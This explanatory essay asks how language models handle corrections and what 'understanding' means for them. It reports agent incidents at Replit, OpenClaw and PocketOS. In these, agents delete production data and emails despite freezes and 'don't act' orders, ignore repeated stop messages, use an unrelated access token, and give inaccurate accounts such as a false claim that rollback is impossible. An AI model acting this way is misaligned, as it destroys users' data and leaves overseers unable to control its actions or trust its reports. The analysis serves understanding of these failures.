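# What "understanding" means for AI systems, and why models can repeat a correction without changing what they do

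## What a language model does with a correction

A language model is a program that developers train to predict the next piece of text. ChatGPT and other chatbots run on such models, and so do coding assistants that edit files and run commands on a user's computer. When a model makes a mistake, the user usually points it out or repeats the rule, and the model replies that the user is right. Often that fixes the problem, but sometimes the model repeats the error a few lines after an apology that stated the rule correctly. Someone who sees this will probably ask whether the model understood the correction at all. This is harder to judge for a model than for a colleague, who can normally follow a rule if they can explain it and admit to breaking it, partly because of how language models produce text.

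In an invented example, a user planning a series of meetings asks a model to write dates with the day first. The model replies that it will put the day first from now on, but the next date it writes is "March 14". The request was clear, the model restated it correctly and anyone can check the result at a glance, so a hard task or a vague instruction is unlikely to explain the mistake.

### How a correction enters the text

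Language models read and write in tokens, short strings of characters that may be words, punctuation marks or fragments. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again, so the model runs once for each token in the reply.

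Two things determine the probabilities. One is the weights, the numbers (billions of them in a large model) that training has set. The other is the context, meaning all the text that the model has before it when it produces the next token: the user's messages, the model's own earlier replies, any standing instructions, and the part of the current reply that already exists. In shorthand, the model computes

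$$P(\text{next token} \mid \text{context};\ \text{weights})$$

A mechanism called attention lets earlier words change how the model represents later ones. In Keller and Eisenmann's illustration, the word "bat" may start out with features of both the animal and the sport, and lose the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier.

A correction typed into a conversation works by the same route. It lengthens the context, and so it changes the probabilities of what follows, while the weights stay exactly as they were. Natangelo (2025), in *The Narrative Continuity Test*, puts it in terms of functions: during a conversation users deal with a function whose parameters they cannot alter, and what looks like learning is text that someone or something has added to the input. Nor does the model itself keep anything between one call and the next. The chat software sends the whole conversation again each time.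 (Software can also save a correction in a file for later conversations, and developers can train it into the weights, but neither happens merely because a user typed it.)

A correction therefore has an effect only while it is in the context, which has a maximum length. In a long enough conversation, the oldest text drops out, even if it is important. Even a correction that is still in the context has no special status. Natangelo points out that models recalculate at each step which parts of the context are relevant, typically favouring recent and similar text, and that they have no lasting record of which facts to keep.

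Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that the user's request cuts the chance of a month-first date from 80 percent to 5 percent each time. Over twenty dates, if each were independent of the rest, the chance of at least one slip would still be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. Real dates in a conversation are not independent, since each one joins the context and can make the next more likely to follow the same format. Still, a single "March 14" is compatible with a correction that did nothing and with one that did a great deal, and only a comparison of the error rates with and without the correction can show which.

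A model that predicts the next word may do more than count how often "dog" or "cat" follows "The best pet is a". Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that the view of models as mere word counters has become hard to defend, because we can infer little from the training task about how the trained model carries it out. Some of its machinery may be crude and some sophisticated. "It only predicts the next word" is therefore a poor explanation of the month-first date, since the same is true of a model that gets the date right.

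### Instruction training, reasoning text and agents

A model trained on large amounts of internet text can continue a document, but a document that contains a request may not continue with someone fulfilling it. Developers therefore train the model further on specially formatted examples, adjusting its weights so that it follows users' instructions. They often add reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's outputs and further training makes the kind they prefer more frequent. This additional training gives the model a general tendency to comply with corrections, which is stored in its weights, while the particular correction a user makes is in the context.

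A real case similar to the date example involved both. ChatGPT used em dashes so heavily that many readers took them for a sign of machine-written text, and it kept using them when users told it to stop. Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen if you tell it not to use em dashes* reported that in November 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, announced that the chatbot would now obey if users put the request in their custom instructions, a field in its settings. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT achieves a new level of intelligence not using the em dash* noted that the announcement followed the release of GPT-5.1, which OpenAI promoted as better at following instructions, and that each user still had to make the request separately. So OpenAI had, by its own account, released a model on which a standing instruction had more effect, but it had not removed the habit from the model's ordinary output. The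 announcement alone does not show how well the change worked, and Gizmodo also pointed to users who had replied to Altman with counterexamples.

Many models now write reasoning text before their final answer. Keller and Eisenmann report that reasoning text improves performance on various tasks that involve logic. In the date example, it might include the sentence "The user wants the day first". That sentence would then be in the context just before the answer, which should make a day-first date more likely. This isn't guaranteed, because the model also produces its reasoning text token by token, and a true sentence there doesn't force later tokens to match it.

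An agent is a language model connected to tools. When the model writes a tool call in the right format, software called the harness opens a file, runs a command or sends a message. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as a loop that takes the user's input, uses the model to generate tool calls or replies, and manages the context to stay within the model's limits. The harness therefore partly determines whether an old correction is still in the model's context when it generates the next action.

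Agents also produce more than one output to check. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* explains that a coding agent's main output is often the code it writes or edits on the user's machine, but that every turn still ends with a message to the user, such as a report that it has added the requested file. If an agent that keeps a calendar were given the date request, it could report that all dates now have the day first while the calendar still shows "March 14". The model generated the report and the calendar entry as separate stretches of text, so somebody has to open the calendar to find out whether they agree.

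The harness could also hide the problem. If a programmer added code that rearranged every date before it reached the user, the dates would all be right whatever the model wrote. Whether "it" took the correction depends on which system "it" refers to. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a trained system, whose weights are frozen, from an embedded system, which is a trained system with access to resources such as tools, a knowledge base or human instructions. In this example, the embedded system handles dates correctly, but the model inside it may be no better than before.

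### Acknowledging, repairing and carrying over

When people say that a model took a correction, they may mean that it acknowledged the correction was right, fixed the answer at hand, or applied the correction to later, different cases.

Suppose a user objects to the date format in "March 14". The model could apologise and leave the date alone, change it to "14 March" without acknowledging the objection, or apologise, change the date, and then write "April 2" in its next message. A reader can check for an acknowledgement by reading the reply, and for a repair by comparing the new answer with the old one. Checking whether the correction lasts takes more work, because someone must give the model further tasks that involve dates, preferably without mentioning the format again, and count how often it uses the corrected format.

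Repair is also easier because the relevant information is close by in the context. The user has just pointed out the error, and the wrong date is nearby. Ten messages later, the user asks for an invitation to the summer party without mentioning day or month order. The model will get the date right only if the earlier correction still influences its output enough.

"Different cases" can resemble the corrected case closely or loosely. A date in a table heading is a close match, and a date in a file name is a looser one. The correction should not change some dates, such as those in a newspaper headline that the user wants quoted exactly or on an American form that requires the month first. A model that reversed those too would be applying the correction too broadly. An evaluator therefore has to decide in advance where the correction applies, which is simple enough for dates but can be contentious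 for a rule such as "be more careful with my files".

Natangelo gives an example with higher stakes. A chatbot has a record that its user has favism, an inherited condition in which certain drugs can destroy red blood cells. The user describes symptoms of a bladder infection, and the model suggests aspirin. When the user objects that people with favism cannot take it, the model suggests nitrofurantoin, an antibiotic that carries the same kind of warning. The model responds to the objection in the narrow sense that it drops the aspirin, but it doesn't apply the reason for the objection to the next drug. Natangelo invented this exchange to illustrate a failure, so it isn't evidence of how often real models fail this way. Unlike the date example, where the same mistake appears twice, it shows that a model can repeat an error while changing its answer, because both drugs carry a warning for people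 with favism.

Users may reward acknowledgement. Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, analysed 10,536 messages that 36 undergraduates had donated from their ChatGPT conversations between December 2022 and January 2024. Apologies by the system were the strongest positive predictor of increased use the following week, stronger than any predictor related to completed tasks. Ammari and colleagues call the mechanism "repair gratification", meaning that students find it gratifying when the system acknowledges a breakdown and then fixes it. That explanation requires both an acknowledgement and a fix, but the predictor is only the apology. The sample is small, the models are old, and a correlation cannot show that the apologies brought the students back. Still, the finding gives some reason not to use satisfaction as a measure of whether corrections work.

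Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, trace the habit of running the three together in ordinary speech to experience with human beings. When a person explains something well, we can reasonably presume that they will also predict, diagnose or control it well, and this is right often enough to be useful. They argue that the presumption becomes hazardous with language models, whose outputs come from many parallel mechanisms of uneven reliability. Applied to the dates, this would suggest that whatever in the model produces the sentence "I will put the day first" may not be what determines the order of "March" and "14". Whether that is true of a given model is an empirical question that the conversation alone cannot settle.

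### What "it understands" may mean

The user originally asked whether the model understood, and people may mean different things by "understood". They may mean that the language model has certain abilities, such as writing dates in the requested order, converting them and spotting one that is wrong. They may mean that it has an internal model of the subject. According to Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, this internal model must track real regularities, connect stably with what it represents and support reliable prediction. Or they may mean that the language model has a conscious experience of grasping what the words mean.

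If understanding consists of abilities, "March 14" is a small piece of direct evidence about whether the model understands the rule. Getting some dates right and others wrong would support the conclusion that the model can state the rule but can't be relied on to apply it. If understanding requires an internal model, the date is only indirect evidence, because a system might represent the rule correctly and still produce the wrong output.

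On both of these readings, understanding and consciousness are separate questions, because a system could have the abilities, or the internal model, without having any experience. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on how to assess consciousness in AI, distinguishes phenomenal consciousness, the subjective feel of being in some state, from access consciousness, in which information is available to a system for reasoning, verbal report or guiding action. The date example raises a puzzle about access, because the rule was available when the model wrote its promise but seems to have had too little influence when it wrote the date. Researchers can investigate this without taking a view on whether the model feels anything.

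Only the third reading ties the two questions together, and philosophers disagree about whether it should. Chen and colleagues treat subjective experience as a requirement that can be added to an account based on abilities or internal models. They also note that there is no widely accepted way to measure it, so someone who insists on the requirement cannot settle the matter by counting how many dates have the day first.

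## Agents that quoted the rule they had just broken

The month-first date in the earlier example was easy to correct, but an agent can make the same kind of mistake with a database or an inbox. Between July 2025 and April 2026, three users described agents that did damage the users thought they had ruled out. Each agent then wrote an apology that mentioned an instruction it had violated. Such reports have continued. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a Claude Code agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds and then apologised.

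### Replit and the code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was testing Replit, a platform where an agent builds and runs software from plain-language requests. According to Fortune, which drew on Lemkin's social media posts, his project was under a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent any change to live systems. The agent nonetheless ran commands that wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

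When Lemkin questioned it, the agent wrote that it had run unauthorised commands, panicked when queries came back empty, and violated explicit instructions to wait for human approval. It called this "a catastrophic failure on my part". It also told him a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work. Lemkin then recovered the data himself. He later told Fortune that in hindsight he would have challenged the agent's account of the damage instead of relying on it.

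So the agent was right that it had deleted the data but wrong about whether Lemkin could undo it. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data. There is no such confirmation that it "panicked". A log of the agent's commands could show whether empty results came just before the deletion. But after mistakes like this, people often write that they panicked, and a model trained on their writing could produce the same sentence regardless of what had happened in its computation.

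Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones, and that it was working on a mode that would let users plan with the agent without risking their code. Since Replit had not yet built this mode, the freeze was probably just an instruction to the agent, with no mechanism to block forbidden commands.

### OpenClaw and the instruction lost in a summary

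Summer Yue, a director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, had used an agent called OpenClaw on a small test inbox for weeks, and it had worked well. In February 2026 she gave it access to her real inbox, asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in Willison, 2026). OpenClaw started deleting emails anyway, more than 200 of them according to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026).

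Yue attributed this to compaction. When a long task is about to fill the model's context, the harness replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary, and the agent continues with only that summary and the most recent messages. She wrote that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and that her original instruction got lost in the process.

A summary that keeps the task but drops the condition on it could do more harm than losing the whole conversation. Suppose it read "The user wants to clear out her inbox; old newsletters are candidates for deletion". An agent that had lost the whole conversation would have had no reason to delete anything. Compaction would also explain why the weeks of testing gave no warning. The test inbox was presumably small enough for the instruction to stay in the context throughout, so Yue had only seen how the agent behaved when it still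 had the rule.

But the lost instruction cannot explain everything that followed. In the screenshot Willison describes, Yue asks at 6:00 p.m. what is going on, then writes "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, one of which carried the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue's messages were too recent for the same compaction to have removed them. PC Gamer (2026) reproduces a reply from another user, who told Yue that the single word "stop" aborts whatever OpenClaw is doing, and that she should repeat it if several tasks are queued. If that is right, the harness may treat the bare word as a command and pass longer messages to the model as ordinary text, perhaps only once the current task has finished. The screenshot doesn't show whether Yue's messages reached the model too late or reached it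 in time but had too little effect.

Yue finally ran to the computer and killed the processes. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* quotes her exchange with the agent afterwards. "I asked you to not action on anything until I approve", she wrote, and asked whether it remembered that. The agent replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it."

Yue's question had just restated the rule, so the model could have written this reply even if compaction had removed every trace of the original instruction. If her account of the compaction is correct, "I remember" was false in the ordinary sense, because the agent was agreeing with a sentence it had just received. She would have learned more by asking what instructions it had about the inbox, without stating them, though her "Do not do that" would still have been a clue. The best evidence would be the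 compaction summary, which someone could read to see whether it included the instruction.

According to TechBriefly, the agent also saved a new rule against bulk operations to its memory. The section on memory files discusses whether such rules work.

### PocketOS and the rule about git commands

Jer Crane's company, PocketOS, makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. Its programmers worked with Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On 24 April 2026 the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test version of the system, when it ran into a problem with a credential. Crane recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway. The agent found an access token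 in an unrelated file and used it to send Railway a single deletion request. The volume held the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

Crane asked the agent why it had done this. The agent began by quoting the words "never guess", in capitals and with an expletive in the middle, and said it had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging. It then quoted a rule from its standing instructions, "NEVER run destructive/irreversible git commands". The rule lists a force push and a hard reset as examples, with an exception for commands that the user explicitly requests.

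Read literally, the rule that the agent quoted did not cover the deletion, which did not involve git. Git is a program that tracks versions of code. Its force push can overwrite a project's shared history, and its hard reset discards changes not yet committed to that history. The command that Crane prints used curl, a general tool for sending requests over the internet, to call Railway's function for deleting volumes.

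In its reply, the agent extended the git rule to cover the deletion, arguing that deleting a database volume is far worse than a force push. That is a sensible reading of the rule's purpose, and a programmer who knew the rule would probably have hesitated to delete the volume. But the agent gave this reading after the deletion and may not have applied it beforehand. Some accounts blur the difference between the rule's wording and this broader reading. Crane refers later in his post to a Cursor rule against "destructive operations". Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, opens with a ban on destructive or irreversible commands in general and quotes the wording about git further down.

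"Never guess" fits the deletion much better, since the agent said it had not checked whether other environments shared the volume, but the source of the phrase is less clear. Crane writes that the "system rules" in the reply are consistent with Cursor's documented instructions and with PocketOS's own rules for the project, but he doesn't match each phrase to its origin. He also doesn't print the question he asked, so "never guess" could have come from the question, as the rule did in Yue's case.

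Reports also disagree about what PocketOS lost, mostly because they describe different days. On 25 April Crane wrote that the company had restored a three-month-old backup and that large gaps remained. Railway found the rest soon afterwards. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, states on Railway's behalf that the customer had all its data back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes a post in which Crane announced the recovery. In *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, Leib (2026) reports that Crane told ABC News that Railway's chief executive had restored the data within 30 minutes of finding out. Two accounts are out of date on this point: Chandler's article of 4 May describes PocketOS as still recovering from the old backup, and an AI-generated incident entry, OECD's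 *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), still lists "significant data loss". Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable, but Railway kept separate disaster backups offsite. PocketOS's customers nonetheless spent more than a day without their recent records, and some had people arriving to collect cars during that time.

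### Why the apologies are weak evidence

Crane described the reply as "the agent on the record, in writing". Other users have drawn similar conclusions. *Tell HN*, a forum thread from January 2026, discussed a Cursor agent that had force-pushed despite a rule to ask permission. One user argued that the agent had acknowledged the rule in its apology, so it "knew". Another answered that the AI had never known anything. The apology establishes neither claim. At most, it shows that the model had the rule available when it wrote the apology, after the force push.

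By then the context now contains the record of the damage, the user's complaint and often the rule, which make an apology a likely continuation. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* argues that the PocketOS agent could list its rules simply because they were in its context, and that with the right prompt it would also confess to killing John F. Kennedy. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* adds that agents can be sycophantic, meaning they tend to produce what will please the user. A user who has just lost a database is likely to want an admission of fault.

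How much an apology reveals depends on how much less likely it would have been if the cause had been different. Suppose someone wants to know whether the rule was in the context when the agent acted. The odds change like this:

$$\frac{P(\text{present} \mid \text{apology})}{P(\text{absent} \mid \text{apology})} = \frac{P(\text{present})}{P(\text{absent})} \times \frac{P(\text{apology} \mid \text{present})}{P(\text{apology} \mid \text{absent})}$$

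Suppose, using made-up numbers, that an agent confronted the way Yue's was apologises 95 percent of the time if it had the rule when it acted, and 90 percent of the time if it did not. Someone who thought there was a 50 percent chance that the agent had the rule should raise that to about 51 percent after seeing the apology. Even a fluent, specific and contrite apology could therefore be almost worthless as evidence that the agent had the rule when it acted.

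Some critics go further and hold that an agent cannot confess to anything. Alvim (2026), in *Bad Vibes*, compares the PocketOS reply to a beetle walking on a keyboard, and points out that the model inside the harness is frozen. But an agent's description of the past could be accurate even if the model's weights are frozen. A flight recorder's program doesn't change during a flight either, and its output is useful because it depends reliably on what happened. Nobody has shown that what the agents say in their apologies about why they acted depends reliably on the actual causes.

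Other claims in the agents' replies can be checked. The PocketOS agent wrote that it had not read Railway's documentation, and anyone with a log of its tool calls could see whether it had opened those pages. It also quoted the git rule exactly, probably from its standing instructions, since Crane is unlikely to have typed out a rule about force pushes while asking about a lost database. But the agent also said that it "guessed", and models can be wrong about what led to their actions, even in simple cases such as explaining how they did a sum. Good evidence of a guess would have to come from something the agent wrote before the deletion, and Crane's post includes only the command and the later reply.

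### Missing, outweighed or overridden

An agent may break a rule because the rule is missing from its context. The rule may also be present but influence the next action less than other text does, such as an error message or the task instructions. Or the agent may knowingly override the rule, meaning that it represents the action as forbidden at the time and takes it anyway. A copy of the context would show whether the rule was missing. If the rule was present, someone could test its influence by restarting the agent many times from the same point, with and without the rule, and comparing how often it took the action. Evidence of a knowing override would come from before the action, such as reasoning text in which the agent mentions the ban and then plans a way around it.

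In the inbox case, the evidence suggests that the model no longer had the rule, at least when it made the first deletions. Yue gave this explanation, and compaction would explain why the trouble began with the larger inbox. But she inferred this as a user, without the text of the summary to confirm it. For the deletions after "Do not do that", it is unclear whether the model had not yet received her messages or had received them but did not act on them.

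At PocketOS the rules were probably in the model's context, because a harness normally supplies standing instructions with every call, and the agent could quote one of them word for word. But "outweighed" is only partly the right description, because the rule it quoted was about git and did not literally apply to the deletion. The agent may have failed to extend that rule to a similar danger, or been wrong about which volume it was deleting, or both. In its reply, the agent said it had expected to affect only staging, which is evidence that it did not knowingly destroy production data, but the whole reply was written after the deletion.

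The Replit case is the hardest to classify. Lemkin had ordered a freeze and the agent broke it, but Fortune's report doesn't establish whether the order was still in the model's context when it generated the deletion command. The agent said it had panicked and violated explicit instructions. That statement would fit an instruction that was outweighed, and perhaps one that was overridden, but an agent whose context had lost the order could also have written it after Lemkin complained.

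Crane mentions an earlier Cursor incident that would be better evidence of an agent breaking a rule that was in its context. He says that in December 2025 a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged this and then immediately ran more commands. Because the agent acknowledged the instruction before violating it, the instruction must have been in its context shortly before it acted. A Cursor employee attributed the incident to a bug in the software that should have enforced the restriction. That explains why nothing blocked the commands, but not why the model generated them.

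None of these accounts is good evidence that an agent knowingly overrode a rule. They don't rule it out either, because most of the public information comes from the users, who saw the messages and the damage but not the computation. Crane was also in a dispute with two suppliers and had contacted lawyers. PC Gamer raised the possibility that Yue's story was not real, because she never tried the plain "stop" command, but it offered no other evidence. In the other two cases, Replit confirmed the deletion, and Railway confirmed the request and the recovery. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic, the two companies best placed to explain what was in the PocketOS agent's context.

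Railway changed its software so that a deletion request like the agent's now takes effect only after 48 hours, and the customer can undo it during that time. The delay protects the data whether an agent has lost the rule, misapplied it or ignored it, but it does not change how likely the model is to send the request.

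## Thought experiments on following rules and understanding them

Forum users argued about whether a Cursor agent "knew" the rule it had broken. One relied on what the agent could say, and another denied that such a system ever knows anything. Philosophers were arguing about both claims long before chatbots existed. In some of their thought experiments, a system gives correct answers, and the question is whether it understands them. In others, someone can state a rule, or agrees to it, and still doesn't act on it, which is closer to what Yue and Crane ran into.

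A thought experiment can show that one thing might happen without another, such as answering correctly without understanding the answer, but not how often this happens or why a particular agent failed in a particular case.

### Searle's Chinese room

In the 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, finds it burnt and storms out without paying. Most people would say he didn't eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't say so. Schank's programs could give the same kind of answer because they contained general information about restaurants. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) objected to the claim that such a program literally understands the story. He called the view behind this claim "strong AI", which holds that a computer running the right program has a mind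 and doesn't merely help us study minds.

Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself alone in a locked room. People outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching the symbols by shape and choosing which symbols to pass back. Unknown to him, they call the batches a script, a story and some questions. They call the rules a program, and they read what he passes back as answers. Eventually the answers are as good as a native speaker's. They also send him stories and questions in English, and they find his answers in both languages equally good, but he understands the English stories and not a word of the Chinese ones.

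Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out the reasoning roughly like this:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system running it comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Strong AI, as stated here, is a claim about every system that runs the program, so one exception would refute it. Critics have mostly questioned whether the man in the room is an exception.

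At Berkeley, Searle heard the objection he calls the systems reply, that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and that this whole system understands Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise all of it, do the calculations in his head and even work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know that the story was about a hamburger. Searle also thought the reply would make understanding far too common, since at some level of description a stomach processes information too.

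The memorising answer works only if a person must understand whatever some part of him understands. The philosopher Jack Copeland rejected this assumption, pointing out that parts of a person's brain may solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball even if the person can't. David Cole imagined a program that answers in both Chinese and Korean. The Chinese answers express one set of memories and beliefs, the Korean answers express another, and each speaker denies knowing the other's language. Cole argued that if there were two minds here, neither could be identical with the man running the program. These arguments don't prove that running the program creates a mind, and Searle could fairly object that his critics' only evidence for one is the program's good answers. But if such a mind wouldn't be the man's, his ignorance of Chinese is poor evidence against its existence.

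The case is also hard to imagine properly. A language model with ten billion weights needs roughly ten billion multiplications to produce one token. A man doing one multiplication a second, without sleeping, would need more than 300 years per token. We should probably not be confident about what he would or wouldn't understand by the end of a conversation.

The robot reply, which Searle associates with Yale, proposes putting the computer inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* connects this with causal theories of reference, on which a word refers to hamburgers partly because actual hamburgers have affected how the speaker uses it. Searle noted that anyone who gives this reply has already conceded that manipulating symbols isn't enough for understanding. He then imagined himself inside the robot, where some of the symbols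 he receives come from the camera and some that he passes out move the legs. He doesn't know this and goes on matching shapes. This again shows only that Searle himself wouldn't understand. If causal links to hamburgers give a symbol its meaning, it isn't obvious why he would have to know about those links.

Searle thought that brains are machines that understand, and that an artefact with the same causal powers as a brain could understand too. He denied only that running a program could be enough by itself. He held that a programmed computer has zero understanding, rather than a partial understanding like his own of German. On this view, a model that gets 95 percent of its dates right understands no more than one that gets half of them right.

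### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, raised a related worry about systems trained only on text. In their thought experiment, two English speakers are stuck on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is excellent at spotting patterns and eventually learns to predict how one of the two will answer the other. It then cuts the cable and starts answering in that person's place. Small talk goes well, but when the remaining islander writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus can't help because it has no idea what bears or sticks are.

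Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them:

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

Here $E$ is the set of expressions and $I$ is the set of communicative intents, which are usually about something outside language. Understanding an expression means recovering the intent from it. The octopus has seen many members of $E$ but none of $I$, so Bender and Koller argue that no amount of further eavesdropping would teach it the relation between them.

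One reply is that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts, not only in links to things outside language. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) attributes this view to Piantadosi and Hill. People can't see or touch prime numbers or justice, so they learn these concepts largely through their connections with others, and a system could pick up many of these connections from text. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle, 2024) explains how language models do something of this kind. They represent each word as a long list of numbers, and words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar lists. Attention then adjusts each word's list to fit the surrounding text.

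Some evidence suggests that relations learned from text can match relations in the world. Van Duijn and colleagues describe two such studies. In the first, Abdou and colleagues found that the relations among colour words in text-only models line up with the relations among the colours as people perceive them. In the second, Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3, an early large language model, a few examples of direction words such as "left" in a small grid world written out as text. GPT-3 could then use direction words missing from the examples. It could still do this when Patel and Pavlick rotated the whole world, which preserves the relations among directions, but not when they scrambled the mapping between words and directions. This suggests that GPT-3 relied on a structure that the words share with the space, although it doesn't show that GPT-3 understood "left" the way a person with a body does.

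Bender and Koller could accept these results and reply that a map of relations still needs a connection to something outside it. Mandelkern and Linzen, whom van Duijn and colleagues also discuss, think the community of speakers may supply that connection. We can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without having been near it because we belong to a community in which the name has a history of use, and models trained on that community's writing might inherit the reference. In a 2022 survey that van Duijn and colleagues cite, roughly half of the language-processing researchers who responded thought a model could gain more than a trivial understanding of language from text alone.

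The bear example is also a weaker test now. A modern model has probably read pages of advice about bears, which the octopus had no chance to do, so a sensible answer from a chatbot wouldn't prove Bender and Koller wrong. Agents are even less like the octopus. Van Duijn and colleagues observe that an agent that deletes a file and then can't open it gets feedback from the world on its use of the words "file" and "delete", though this feedback mostly reaches the model as more text in its context. The PocketOS agent could act on volumes as well as talk about them, but it still deleted the wrong one.

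Neither thought experiment explains why a system would repeat an error after someone corrected it. Searle stipulates that the room's answers are perfect. If the rule book were faulty, the man might pass out a fluent Chinese apology and then repeat the mistake. A better rule book would remove the mistake without teaching him any Chinese. The octopus fails only when the conversation turns to things it has never encountered. Putting the day before the month is a pattern in the text, which the octopus could learn from the cable without knowing what a day is. Even if Bender and Koller are right about meaning, their argument doesn't explain why a model wrote "March 14" after agreeing to write "14 March".

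### Wittgenstein's pupil

Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) comes closer to that problem. In section 143 a teacher trains a pupil to write out series of numbers. By section 185 the pupil can continue a series when given an order such as "+2", and he has passed every test up to 1000. When the teacher has him go past 1000, he writes 1004, 1008, 1012. In the exchange that follows, which Ginsborg quotes in *Wittgenstein on going on*, the teacher tells him he should have added two. The pupil is puzzled, because he thought he was continuing the series as he was supposed to, and he insists that he went on in the same way.

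Wittgenstein suggests that this pupil may find it natural to take "+2" as we would take the order to add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000 and so on:

$$f(n) = \begin{cases} n+2 & \text{if } n < 1000 \\ n+4 & \text{if } 1000 \le n < 2000 \\ n+6 & \text{if } 2000 \le n < 3000 \end{cases}$$

Every exercise in his training fits this rule as well as it fits ours. Vinten (2013) explains that repeating the original instructions would not help, because the pupil believes he is following them. The teacher could add that 1002 comes after 1000. This rules out the function above, but not one that adds 2 up to 1002 and 4 after that. Infinitely many rules will fit any finite list of corrections. An explanation in words may not help either, since the pupil could understand "add the same number each time" in his own unusual way. Wittgenstein says in section 145 that the effect of any further explanation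 depends on how the pupil reacts to it.

Saul Kripke, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), drew from such cases the radical conclusion that no fact about a person settles which rule they meant. Vinten reads Wittgenstein as allowing that "add 2" does determine the correct way to go on. One can leave that dispute unsettled and still accept the more modest claim that examples and explanations teach a rule only to a learner who already tends to generalise roughly as the teacher does. Most children do, which is why real teachers seldom meet this pupil. Whether a language model does depends on what training has done to its weights, and people can investigate this by giving the model new cases.

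Unlike the model in the date example, the pupil defends 1004, and he would mark it as right if the teacher gave him a list of answers to check. The user could also ask the model to mark a list of dates. If it marks "March 14" as wrong, it probably hasn't adopted a deviant version of the rule, but has trouble applying a rule it can use to judge dates. If it marks "March 14" as right, perhaps because it took the request to cover the meeting table and not the email about the table, the pupil is a good comparison. Repeating the request would then do little, and the user should explain which dates it covers.

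Natangelo's invented chatbot, which dropped aspirin after being corrected and then suggested nitrofurantoin, is a better match for the pupil. When it dropped aspirin, it could have taken the correction to mean either "no aspirin" or "no drugs that are dangerous for people with favism", and only its next suggestion distinguishes between the two readings. The git rule at PocketOS left a similar gap between its wording and its purpose.

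Wittgenstein also considers people who have the right formula in mind. In section 151, someone watches another person write 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 and tries formulas until one fits:

$$a_n = n^2 + n - 1$$

He exclaims that he can go on, but in the next section Wittgenstein points out that the formula could occur to someone who didn't understand the series. What the person goes on to write is still a criterion of whether he has understood. Wittgenstein declines to say how far the pupil must continue the series correctly, and requires only that he succeed often, not once in a hundred attempts. He also denies there is a sharp line between a random mistake and a systematic one. On this view, we can't decide from a single "March 14" whether the model has failed to understand, and there may be no exact error rate at which we should start saying it has.

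### Carroll's tortoise

The pupil disagrees with his teacher about what the rule requires. Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), describes a character who seems to agree with everything. Achilles and the Tortoise are discussing a step from Euclid's geometry:

- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
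- Z: The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B and challenges Achilles to force him, by logic, to accept Z. Achilles asks him to accept a further statement, C, which links them. The Tortoise agrees as soon as Achilles has written it down, but he still doesn't accept Z. Achilles needs another link, and then another:

$$\begin{aligned} C &: (A \land B) \rightarrow Z \\ D &: (A \land B \land C) \rightarrow Z \\ E &: (A \land B \land C \land D) \rightarrow Z \end{aligned}$$

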